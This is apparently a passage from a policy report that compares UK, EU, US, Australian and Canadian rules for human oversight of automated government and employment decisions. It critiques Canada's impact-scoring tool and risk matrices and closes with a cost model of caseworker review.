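The law may also change. According to AK Europa, the Commission has proposed moving away from the general ban and making automated decisions easier. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups, reports that as of March 2026 a draft compromise among member states appeared to drop the change to Article 22.

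### The UK's new default, and what employers were doing

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces it with Articles 22A to 22D. On 28 January 2026, the official UK text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) still marked most of this change as not yet in force. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, treats the new articles as current law in *Meaningful human involvement*, its findings on automated recruitment.

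Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When judging whether involvement is meaningful, organisations must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. This test is stricter than only requiring a person to be present, but the restrictions on solely automated decisions are now looser. Organisations may generally make significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

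Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. An agency could automate these decisions only with the claimant's explicit consent, or where a contract or law provides a basis and there is a substantial public interest. Disability benefits would usually fall under these limits, but a benefit that depends only on income might not. For benefits outside these limits, UK law permits a human out of the loop even when the harm could be severe.

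How well the safeguards protect a claimant depends largely on when the claimant can get a person to intervene. Article 22C sets no deadline, although ministers can make regulations about how and when the safeguards must work. If a caseworker reviews the case before the payment stops, the claimant has something close to human supervision, but a review two months later is only an appeal.

The distinction also creates a risk for claimants whose review is a formality. An organisation does not owe the Article 22C safeguards for decisions with meaningful human involvement, since a person has already considered the case. If the agency mistakes its caseworkers' approvals for meaningful involvement, claimants get neither a proper review nor the safeguards meant to replace it.

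The ICO saw evidence indicating that employers were using recruitment tools to make solely automated decisions. Most of these employers thought the tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at candidates' scores on a dashboard and selected people by hand. But managers facing many applications were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

In the ICO's case study, a tool rates each job candidate red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated. Green candidates may get a careful human assessment, so candidates the tool rates red can receive less human involvement than others in the same recruitment round.

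The ICO does not report how many employers it examined or how often managers skipped low scorers, so its findings do not show how common the problem is. It cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals reported automating rejections entirely. That figure presumably excludes employers who believed that a manager's glance counted as review.

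The ICO's test for meaningful human involvement is whether a person can really influence the decision before it is applied and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Helping to design the scoring tool does not qualify, because that happens long before the tool assesses a particular candidate. Employers can either ensure meaningful involvement for every candidate or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards.

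### US and Australian rules for government agencies

The White House Office of Management and Budget also bases its guidance for US federal agencies on the effect of a decision. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people's rights or safety. "Principal basis" is close to the SCHUFA test, since both depend on how much weight the output has in the decision.

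The memorandum gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for these systems, including testing before deployment, impact assessments, ongoing monitoring, operator training, human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency that could not comply had to stop using the system unless its chief AI officer granted a waiver. Oversight had to suit the use and include a fail-safe where practicable, so the agency could choose whether a person approved decisions or supervised the system.

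Australia's federal government uses a matrix. *Risk assessment for use of AI*, on its digital policy site, gives agencies a five-by-five grid. Likelihood runs from rare through unlikely, possible and likely to almost certain. The table below shows how likely a harm of each consequence level has to be for each rating:

| Consequence | Low rating | Medium rating | High rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Insignificant** | Possible or less likely | Likely or almost certain | Never |
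| **Minor** | Unlikely or rare | Possible or more likely | Never |
| **Moderate** | Rare | From unlikely to likely | Almost certain |
| **Major** | Never | Unlikely or rare | Possible or more likely |
| **Severe** | Never | Rare | Anything more likely than rare |

Accuracy can change the rating here, unlike under the AI Act. If a severe harm becomes rare instead of unlikely, the rating falls from high to medium. Agencies are also told to consider the system's risk controls, so a caseworker's check could lower the rating. Under the EU's draft guidelines, such a check can't lower a system's classification.

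The grid does not attach a level of human oversight to any rating. In the 2024 pilot of Australia's AI assurance framework, an agency could stop after the initial assessment if every risk was low, while a medium or high rating led to a fuller assessment. Officials still had to decide who would check the system's decisions. Canada's federal directive, by contrast, ties human involvement to a scored impact level.

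*Risk consequence guidance table* helps Australian agencies choose a consequence level, but its levels are hard to apply to a wrongly stopped benefit. For harm to people, "minor" means isolated incidents with mild effects, "major" means significant public harm with potentially lasting damage, and "severe" means profound harm across broad segments of the public. Each higher level describes harm that is both more serious and more widespread. If a family loses its home because its benefit was wrongly stopped, that is an isolated incident, but its effects are not mild. An official who focused on the number of people affected could rate it several levels lower than one who focused on how badly the family was harmed.

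### What a reviewer needs

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), drawing on research by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, says that useful review requires a reviewer with a way to intervene, relevant information, the authority to override the system and "fitting intentions".

The last condition adds to the usual definition of meaningful human involvement. A caseworker with all the skills and powers the job requires may still approve doubtful stops because a manager rewards the number of cases closed. EDPS gives the example of Australia's Robodebt scheme, where targets favoured the volume of debt notices over their accuracy, a problem that better training would not have corrected.

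The EDPS also suggests that organisations presume a system is automated when its users rely heavily on its recommendations. The benefits agency would then have to prepare for caseworkers accepting every recommendation, instead of assuming that they will catch the system's mistakes.

The Dutch privacy regulator published similar guidance in July 2025. It covers the assessors, the technology, the working process and governance, according to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). Assessors have to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. In the benefits agency, for example, a caseworker who checks only that the system read the income records correctly won't discover that the claimant has since lost their job. The regulator also wants organisations to monitor how often assessors override the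 algorithm.

In May 2026 EDPS turned its advice into a self-assessment for EU institutions, EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. It makes several of the conditions easier to observe:

| What the reviewer needs | How it can be missing | What the EDPS checklist proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Some managers in Polish job centres discouraged or prohibited advisers from overriding a profiling system | A written right to override, and power to halt the whole system without reprisal |
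| Time | One caseworker has to clear a queue meant for three | A maximum workload for each shift |
| Information | The screen shows a score and no reasons | A plain-language explanation and a confidence score |
| Competence | Staff don't recognise the system's typical mistakes | Exercises based on known failures |
| Attention | Errors are so rare that the caseworker stops looking for them | Planted errors, with the accuracy and speed of the response recorded |

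An organisation can test whether reviewers catch mistakes by planting errors to which it already knows the right answer. A low override rate does not show whether reviewers are paying attention. EDPS cites an external audit which found that police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That might reflect good recommendations or inattentive officers.

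The checklist adjusts oversight to risk, but differently from the published matrices. High-risk processing calls for more formal and robust procedures, and lower-risk processing may have lighter ones. For decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, the checklist proposes that more than one person review the case independently. In its 2025 report, the EDPS distinguished a second reviewer who sees the first one's conclusion from one who does not. A reviewer who does not see it has less reason to simply agree, though this arrangement takes at least as much work.

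The checklist also includes sampling decision logs, with 10% as an example. At that rate, sampling alone would leave nine in ten claimants with no individual review.

### The objection that oversight excuses faulty systems

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted solely automated decisions, some required officials to keep their discretion, and others required meaningful human input. Green argued that all of them depend on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, but that the evidence, much of it from controlled experiments, suggests people cannot.

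If Green is right about that, requiring oversight can do harm rather than just fail to help. Suppose officials at the benefits agency learn in testing that their system often flags people who are entitled to payments. They might reject the system if no caseworker were involved, but with one in the process they can describe the errors as manageable and go ahead. The caseworker misses most of the mistakes, but the agency has someone to blame when a claimant is evicted. EDPS describes the same problem using Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone", which means a person who takes the blame for a failure in a system they barely control.

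Green proposes instead that institutions justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide empirical evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

The benefits agency could test its caseworkers on 1,000 old cases, including 50 in which it knows the system wrongly proposed stopping someone's payments. If they caught 10, the detection rate would be 20%, and 40 entitled people would still have lost their payments. The agency could no longer treat the caseworkers' approval as a reason to accept the system's error rate. A good result would be less conclusive, since people who know they are in a trial may be more careful than they will be after a year of routine work, which is a good reason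 to keep planting errors after deployment.

Johann Laux similarly distrusts human overseers but would organise oversight around that distrust. EDPS summarises six principles from his *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Organisations would have to justify each system in a detailed report. Overseers would serve limited terms or rotate, several people or bodies would share decisions, and each body would have a narrow mandate. People affected could go to court. Organisations would also have to publish the results of testing their oversight and make clear whether that oversight is genuine or symbolic.

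Laux accepts much of Green's case, and his requirements for justification and published testing would expose an agency that used a caseworker as cover for a bad system. He differs mainly in being more confident that better institutions can make human oversight worth having. Rotation and shared decisions help when one person becomes complacent or too close to the supplier, but they help less when the whole office shares a problem. If every caseworker has the same target for closing cases, a second reviewer has the same reason as the first to approve a stop without proper scrutiny. The EDPS also cites research suggesting that institutionalised distrust may fail where an organisation's own norms are biased. Laux concedes that his design would not guarantee risk-free AI and calls it a "general scaffolding" for local arrangements.

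Regulators have moved somewhat closer to Green's position. EDPS says that relying on people as the last safeguard risks legitimising defective systems, and it recommends institutional review, such as public evaluation and approval before deployment. Under its checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into production until the risks have been properly mitigated. EDPS also proposes measuring error detection, which would give an agency some of the evidence Green wants.

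But the checklist is a voluntary tool for EU institutions, and the EDPS says it is not a formal test of compliance. It sets no detection rate below which an institution should stop using a system. Although Article 14 will bind far more organisations from December 2027, it does not require a benefits agency to test, before a system goes live, how many wrongly stopped benefits its caseworkers catch. Green's central demand is therefore still mostly a recommendation.

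## Canada's scored impact levels for government decisions

Canada's federal government has the most fully specified scheme for matching human oversight to risk. A department answers a fixed questionnaire about any system that helps make decisions about people, and its answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels. The level determines, among other things, whether the system may decide alone or a person has to make the final decision.

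Two departments using the same software should therefore reach more similar ratings than they would with the published matrices. But the score includes many factors besides the harm a decision could do, and a department can sometimes add enough other safeguards to lower the score to a level that doesn't require a human decision-maker.

### Which systems the rules cover

The rules are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Treasury Board is a committee of ministers that oversees federal administration, and the Secretariat is the department that supports it. The directive took effect in April 2019, and federal departments must follow it only for systems they developed or bought after 1 April 2020.

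The directive defines an automated decision system as any technology that assists or replaces the judgement of a human decision-maker, whether it is a simple set of rules or a neural network. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that this includes systems where an officer makes the final decision. Canada thus avoids the problem with the word "solely" in European privacy law. If the benefits agency were a Canadian federal department, it would have to assess its software even if a caseworker approved every decision to stop a payment.

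### Four levels and one dividing line

The 2023 text of the directive defines the levels by how much a decision affects people's rights, health and economic interests, among other things, and by how long the effects last:

| Level | Impact | Typical duration and reversibility | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Brief and reversible | The system may decide alone |
| II | Moderate | Short-term and likely reversible | The system may decide alone |
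| III | High | Ongoing and difficult to reverse | People intervene at specific points, and a person makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high | Perpetual and irreversible | Same as Level III |

Canada defines each level partly by reversibility, whereas Singapore's framework mentions it only in a footnote. The benefits agency would still have to decide whether to count only the missed payments, which suggest Level II, or also the loss of a flat, which suggests Level III or IV.

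The directive requires a human in the loop at Levels III and IV and allows the human to be out of the loop at Levels I and II. It has no middle tier for a supervisor who watches the system and can step in. A benefits system that moves from Level II to Level III therefore goes from requiring no human involvement to requiring a person to decide every case.

The other differences between levels are less visible to a claimant. The head of the department must approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board must approve a Level IV system. From Level II upwards, experts must review the system, and the department must give an explanation to anyone it denies a benefit.

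In November 2024 the Secretariat proposed changes to the directive as part of its fourth review. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) would keep the final decision with a human at Levels III and IV, and add that people should review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness. At Levels I and II the system could still decide without direct human involvement, but people would take part in quality assurance and be able to override its decisions. The override could come after a decision has taken effect, such as after a payment has stopped, so this isn't necessarily supervision by a human over the loop.

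At least some of these changes now apply. The Secretariat's guidance of May 2026 refers to a duty to approve updated assessments, a duty that appears in the 2024 proposal but not in the 2023 text. It also confirms that human involvement still increases with the impact level. *Law at the Speed of AI*, a legal paper from November 2026, presents a final decision by a human as the current rule for the two highest levels, although it cites the 2023 version. The review therefore seems to have kept the dividing line between Levels II and III.

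### Turning 65 answers into a level

Departments calculate the level with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points:

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project, including the reasons for automating | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
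| Impact on people and ecosystems | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Total** | **65** | **169** |

The tool converts the points into a percentage of 169. Level I covers scores up to 25%, Level II covers 26% to 50%, Level III covers 51% to 75%, and Level IV covers anything higher.

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, meaning what the department has done to manage the risks. If the department earns at least 80% of these points (62 or more), the tool deducts 15% from the raw risk score. Otherwise, the score doesn't change.

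Suppose the benefits agency's system has a raw score of 90:

| Mitigation points | Final score | Share of 169 | Level | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 90 | 53% | III | A person must make the final decision |
| 62 | 76.5 | 45% | II | The system may decide alone |

One more mitigation point removes the requirement for a caseworker, even though stopping a payment does as much harm as before. The deduction has this effect on any raw score from 87 to 99, about a third of the whole-number scores in the Level III band.

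Consultations account for only 10 of the mitigation points, so the agency could consult nobody and still qualify for the deduction with 62 of the other 67. Those 67 points cover data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, which includes audit trails and ways for people to challenge a decision. These measures are valuable, and better data may prevent some errors. But an audit trail mainly helps a claimant prove what went wrong after the money has stopped, while a caseworker who has to approve the decision might prevent the error.

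The deduction also brings back some of the circularity in Hong Kong's framework. The score before the deduction roughly measures inherent risk, but the deduction makes it partly a measure of residual risk. The scheme then uses this lower score to decide whether the agency needs one of the strongest safeguards. If the agency earns some of its mitigation points for letting staff override the system, the possibility that a person will intervene helps remove the requirement for a human decision.

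The Secretariat's guidance limits this somewhat. Implementing the measures required at a given level does not change that level; only a new assessment does. But departments have to complete the assessment twice anyway, once when design begins and again before launch, so safeguards added in between could presumably count towards the deduction the second time.

There is a reasonable case for rewarding mitigation, because otherwise a department that tested its data carefully would face the same requirements as one that did the minimum. The Secretariat could keep the incentive and avoid the problem by using the raw score to decide whether a person makes the final decision, and letting mitigation reduce other requirements, such as how senior the official approving the system must be.

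### How much of the score is about harm

Likelihood barely counts toward the score. None of the six areas covers how often the system will be wrong. The closest questions concern data quality, how well the system performs for different groups of people, and whether anyone can explain its results. If the benefits agency reduced its wrongful stops from one in ten to one in a thousand, its score would probably stay much the same.

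The fourth review proposed asking what the impact would be if the system wrongly included or overlooked someone, with answers from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". The answers rate how severe an error would be, but not how often errors occur. The review also proposed testing systems for accuracy before launch, but as a separate requirement that doesn't affect the impact level.

Departments complete the first assessment before they build the system, when they can only guess at its accuracy. If the score included the error rate, an optimistic guess could excuse them from human review. The EU's list of high-risk uses doesn't rely on such guesses either. But it treats every system for deciding on benefits as high-risk unless the system qualifies for an exemption, whereas Canada's score also depends on the data and the technology.

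As a result, severity has less influence on the level than the written definitions suggest. A system that scored the maximum for impact and type of decision, and zero in the other four areas, would have 60 points, or 36%, which is Level II. A system with the opposite scores would have 109 points, or 64%, and would need a human to make the final decision despite scoring zero for impact. Real systems are unlikely to be this extreme, since serious decisions about people usually involve personal data. But the directive bases each department's duties on the questionnaire result, so a decision that matches the description of Level III can still be scored as Level II.

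Unknown answers also lower the score because, under the guidance, departments choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has the same instruction. Risk questions are worth a maximum of 2.6 points on average. If the benefits agency had a true raw score of 90 and lost 2.6 points on each of three unknown answers, it would drop to about 82 points, or 49%, and to Level II.

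The second assessment should catch some of these gaps, because the agency will know more about its system by then. It would still be safer to require agencies to choose the highest-scoring answer when they do not know the true one, which would give them a reason to find out. Under the present rule, an agency that investigates whether its system harms disabled claimants can raise its score but not lower it.

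Outside critics have focused more on the format. In Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, the researcher Fenwick McKelvey describes the criticisms that a questionnaire may be a weak way to evaluate a system and that the impact score leaves room for interpretation. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, warns that scores from such tools can create risk if people misread them or the guidance is inadequate.

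### Automatic approvals and human refusals

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses a system to sort overseas applications for temporary resident visas. IRCC first published an assessment of the system in January 2022, according to the government's Open Government Portal. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the assessment and an expert review of the system with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

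The assessment puts the system at Level II, so the directive would allow it to decide applications alone. IRCC gives it a narrower role:

1. The system sorts applications into tiers by complexity.
2. It automatically finds some applicants eligible for a visa, but it cannot refuse anyone.
3. An officer checks whether those applicants are admissible to Canada, and can reconsider their eligibility if new information affects it.
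4. Officers make the final decision on every application, including all refusals.

Oversight depends on the outcome of the decision as well as the system's overall rating. A mistaken refusal may keep someone from a job or a family event. A mistaken finding of eligibility does the applicant no immediate harm, though it may harm the public if the person should not have received a visa, which is one reason an officer does a later check. IRCC therefore requires a person to make refusals but saves time by automating findings of eligibility.

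Officers also don't see the sorting rules or the system's analysis, according to the assessment. This should reduce automation bias, because they have no score to defer to. The EDPS checklist recommends giving reviewers an explanation and a confidence score. A caseworker needs the explanation to approve or reject a system's proposal, but an officer who decides the case afresh doesn't.

The separation may not be complete. An officer who receives an application with no finding of eligibility could guess that the system did not classify it as straightforward. The officer might then look harder for reasons to refuse it, even without seeing a score.

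Automating only favourable findings can also treat people unequally. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 eligible applicants, officers wrongly refuse 5% of the eligible people they assess, and nobody loses an automatic finding later. If the system finds 600 people eligible in the first group and 200 in the second, officers assess the remaining 400 and 800, and wrongly refuse 20 people in the first group and 40 in the second. The system has refused nobody and the officers have been equally accurate with both groups, but an eligible person in the second group is twice as likely to be wrongly refused.

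IRCC's assessment rates the system's effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the system automates only favourable findings. Das and colleagues argue that the assessment also misses the effects of waiting. One applicant reported that the official processing time had risen from around 210 days to over 390. Another wanted her parents to visit before she gave birth in November, and worried that a further refusal would hurt their chances.

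These accounts show how much a delay can matter, but they don't show that the sorting system caused any. The researchers collected 3,227 posts, only about 5% of them in groups specifically about these visas, and they don't treat the posts as representative. Some delays may have nothing to do with automation. Still, a system that moves simple cases forward could leave the others waiting longer, and a rule about who makes the final decision would not prevent that.

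How much a human refusal protects an applicant depends on how the officer reaches it. Since 2018, IRCC has also used Chinook, a separate Excel-based tool that condenses application files so officers can work faster. Das and colleagues report that immigration lawyers and advocates worried that officers relied on condensed information and gave generic reasons for refusal. IRCC says Chinook is not AI and does not make decisions. Even so, an officer who reads only a summary is less likely to notice a fact that should change the result.

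Canada's National Research Council, which carried out the expert review, praised IRCC's use of a decision tree, a model whose steps people can follow, but suggested trying more complex methods as well. IRCC kept the decision tree because it is easier to explain. The review mainly evaluated how IRCC built the model, rather than how officers made decisions, so it is better evidence about the software than about the officers who are supposed to protect applicants from a wrong refusal.

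The benefits agency could adopt a similar design. Its system would approve continued payments in straightforward cases, and caseworkers would assess the rest without seeing a fraud score. Working from each claimant's file would take longer than approving a list of proposed payment stops, but caseworkers would be making the decisions themselves.

### Missing assessments and missing results

Departments were slow to publish assessments. Research Money, citing the *Globe and Mail*, reported early on that only one had appeared, submitted by the Treasury Board about its own system. By the third review, the total was five, according to Bitar, Hall and Deshaies in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*. They gave several possible reasons: the directive did not cover older systems, the pandemic had taken up departments' resources, and many federal institutions may not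 have known about it.

Departments have since published more assessments on the Open Government Portal, including those of tools for processing privately sponsored refugees' applications and of a pilot project in government hiring. In 2025 they added one for inspections of employers of temporary foreign workers and one for facial recognition in the passport programme. Several of these systems affect people's liberty or livelihoods, so the scheme covers decisions where a mistake is serious.

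It is harder to tell how many assessments are missing. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, writes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that the assessments are meant to be on the portal, "and some are". In November 2025 the government launched a public register of its AI systems (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, counted 409 systems from 42 departments and agencies in the register.

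Most of those 409 systems probably don't need an assessment. The researchers found that 86% were for internal use, and many AI tools have no part in decisions about anyone's rights or benefits. Comparing the register with the portal would therefore greatly exaggerate the number of missing assessments. The register would be more useful for checking compliance if it linked each system to its assessment, as Scassa recommends. The researchers also found that the register systematically obscures the human discretion and training that the systems depend on.

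Enforcement has been light. Possible consequences for breaking the directive range from extra training to financial penalties, but Bitar and colleagues reported that the Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action. Their review, which represents the views of the Secretariat's policy team rather than the government, concentrated on gaps in the rules:

- The directive did not cover decisions about federal employees.
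- It required a "meaningful explanation" without defining one.
- It addressed bias in data but not bias in the model.
- It did not make clear when departments had to publish their assessments.

The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* followed in April 2023. Among other changes, they extended the directive to internal services and required departments to publish both the assessment and the findings of the expert review before launch.

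Bitar and colleagues also recognised that automation bias could interfere with the human decision at Levels III and IV. The directive responds mainly with training, which may help caseworkers understand a system's weaknesses. But the directive does not set a minimum rate for detecting errors or require tests with planted errors, so a routine sign-off could satisfy the rule that a human make the final decision.

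The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) includes proposals to improve compliance. A senior official would approve each assessment and send the Secretariat a summary of how the system meets the directive's requirements before launch, and the Secretariat would publish an annual summary of these reports. This would make it harder for a department to overlook the directive, although the department would still be reporting on itself. AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends further measures, including continuous monitoring and mandatory safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

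Departments would also have to record complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides of the system, and use these records to correct problems. The benefits agency could then calculate how often people override the system, but not what share of its errors they catch, because unnoticed errors would not be recorded.

No published evaluation appears to show whether the levels reduce harm. The directive requires departments to publish information on how effective and efficient their systems are, but the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* page still listed guidance on this requirement as "upcoming" during the fourth review. The directive treats effectiveness as meeting a programme's objectives, so a benefits agency could report faster decisions and lower costs without saying how many entitled people lost their payments.

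A second version of the AI register may bring more evidence. The Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* sets a deadline of the end of 2026 for it and calls for information on success metrics, quality assurance and bias. But to test the line between Levels II and III, departments would have to compare wrongful decisions in similar systems with and without a human making the final decision. They could start with systems whose raw scores fall between 87 and 99, because a 15% deduction can put two almost equally risky systems on opposite sides of that line.

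## Whether severity and likelihood are enough to choose the level

Choosing oversight from a risk rating makes sense only if the rating ranks decisions correctly by danger and closer oversight makes the dangerous ones safer. Research on risk matrices in engineering, health care and aviation gives reasons to doubt the ranking, especially when severe harms are rare. Whether oversight makes a decision safer depends on how many errors the reviewer catches and on the drawbacks of checking, which severity and likelihood don't measure.

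### Rankings in the wrong order

A matrix is meant to approximate a simple calculation, likelihood multiplied by severity. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that the two can disagree. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and a two-by-two matrix divides each of them at 0.5:

| Decision | Likelihood | Severity | Product | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 (low) | 0.95 (high) | 0.43 | Medium |
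| B | 0.55 (high) | 0.55 (high) | 0.30 | High |

Decision A carries the larger risk, but B gets the higher rating and therefore the closer oversight.

This happens because each cell covers a wide range of risks. The product of severity and likelihood runs from 0.25 to 1 in the high-risk cell, from 0 to 0.25 in the low-risk cell, and from 0 to 0.5 in each of the two medium cells. A high-risk decision is never less risky than a low-risk one, but a medium-risk decision can be less risky than a low-risk one or more risky than a high-risk one. A finer grid reduces these overlaps but doesn't remove them. Cox concluded that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%.

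Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that a risk matrix agrees with the underlying quantities only if its designer follows certain rules, which many designers don't. JPT, a petroleum-engineering magazine, describes a review in which most of the papers examined coloured their matrices inconsistently, so that some red cells ("unacceptable") were less risky than some yellow ones ("monitor").

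The problem is worst when severe harms are rare and mild harms are frequent. Suppose the likelihood and severity of every decision add up to 0.75. A decision with severity 0.6 then has likelihood 0.15, so its risk, the product of the two, is 0.09. The same two-by-two matrix rates it medium. A decision with severity 0.4 has likelihood 0.35 and a risk of 0.14, but the matrix rates it low. In this example, every medium-rated decision is less risky than every low-rated one. Using the matrix to pick the riskier of a medium-rated and a low-rated decision would therefore always give the wrong answer, while tossing a coin would give the right one half the time.

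AI systems probably often follow this pattern. An organisation is likely to test software that can stop someone's income more carefully than software that recommends groceries, so serious errors become rarer than trivial ones. The published frameworks also disagree most about severe but rare harm, the cell where the rating is least reliable.

*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested Cox's argument on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The more severe infections were indeed rarer, with a correlation of −0.81. The matrix gave the same low rating to infections whose calculated risks differed a thousandfold, but it put none of the real infections in the wrong order. The researchers produced a reversal only by adding artificial data points from a curve fitted to the real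 ones. They concluded that the problem was real but limited in practice. Their data allowed only a limited test of this, because none of the infections fell into the higher-risk categories.

### The same risk in different hands

A matrix also works only if different people put the same risk in the same cell. Kosovac, Davidson and Malano (2019), in *Are We Objective?*, asked 77 project decision-makers at four Melbourne water authorities to rate seven fictional projects using their own organisation's method. The scores ran up to 25. Replacing a pipe along a busy road, a routine job for these people, got scores from 1 to 20. Every project got at least one score of 1 or 2 (low risk) and at least one of 20 or more (extreme risk). Scores also varied widely within each organisation.

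In *How subjective is technical risk assessment?*, an episode of their podcast The Safety of Work, the safety scientists David Provan and Drew Rae find several weaknesses in this study. The participants read only a couple of paragraphs about each project and had to guess which safety measures would be in place, and Rae considers the statistical methods "a little bit dodgy". Fuller descriptions would probably have brought the scores closer together, but a Canadian department that rates an AI system before building it doesn't have a full description either.

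More time and information don't always produce agreement. In *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) found that ratings of hazards in public leisure activities still varied widely after lengthy reflection. They attributed the differences to people's worldviews and beliefs, which assessors seldom acknowledge. In *Do experts agree when assessing risks?*, Karanikas and Kaspers (2016) found low to moderate agreement among 10 accident investigators who assessed 12 real events at a large European airline.

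Severity is hard to agree on even after the harm has happened. *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* measured agreement among Korean nurses on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.21 on how much harm a patient had suffered and 0.28 on how long it would last.

Officials rating the benefits system face a similar choice about whether to count only the missed payments or also the lost flat. They may disagree more or less than people rating pipes, flights and hospital incidents, because benefit decisions are different. But if the rating sets the oversight level, which official fills in the form could determine whether a caseworker looks at a claimant's file.

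### Why organisations keep using matrices

Matrices are cheap, quick and easy to explain. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, argues that they keep workshops focused and promote discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. At the benefits agency, an argument about likelihood might reveal that the income records are months out of date, which the managers who bought the software didn't know. Wall (2011) reports in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* that people often defend matrices as the only approach available. Vatanpour and colleagues would also keep them, provided that they inform decisions but don't determine them.

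Better design can fix some of the faults. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, ran two randomised online experiments with 2,699 participants in total. They found that people did not always understand a matrix better than plain text, but did better when the axis labels grew as fast as the quantities they represented, for example 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes making the ratings coherent by basing them on probability forecasts. This approach suits weather warnings better than benefit decisions, because few agencies have a forecast of how many claimants a mistake would make homeless.

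Provan and Rae suggest, half-jokingly, that a risk matrix may need only two cells, one for risks that need more work and one for risks that don't. A matrix can probably sort risks this way, since almost anyone would put a grocery recommender and a system that stops benefits in different cells. But choosing whether a caseworker should approve every decision to stop benefits, supervise the system or leave it alone requires an estimate of how much the caseworker would help.

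### What a reviewer adds

Consider a hypothetical benefits agency whose system proposes stopping 10,000 people's payments. The figures are invented and could be in any currency:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Probability that a proposed stop is wrong | 2% |
| *S* | Average harm from a wrongful stop | 5,000 |
| *d* | Detection rate for wrongful stops | Varies |
| *f* | Share of correct stops that the reviewer wrongly reverses | 2% |
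| *C* | Cost of each wrongful reversal | 500 |
| *r* | Cost of reviewing one case | 20 |

With no review, the expected loss per case is *pS*, which is 100. If a caseworker reviews every case, the expected loss per case is:

***pS*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*fC* + *r***

The formula adds the harm from wrongful stops that the caseworker misses, the cost of reversing stops that were correct, and the cost of the caseworker's time. A reversible harm has a lower *S* because part of the loss can be undone. If waiting for the reviewer causes harm, as it would with a car's emergency braking, *r* should include that harm.

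| Arrangement | Detection rate | Wrongful stops that go through | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | None | 200 | 1,000,000 |
| Caseworker reviews every stop | 50% | 100 | 798,000 |
| Caseworker reviews every stop | 10% | 180 | 1,198,000 |
| Supervisor can halt stops in a flagged tenth | 50% | 140 | 728,800 |

Reviewing every case saves more than it costs if the caseworker catches half the errors, but not if they catch only a tenth. It breaks even when the caseworker catches about 30%, because the harm prevented per case (*pSd*) then equals the 29.80 that the agency spends on review and loses through wrongful reversals. The next section describes experiments that measured how many errors people catch.

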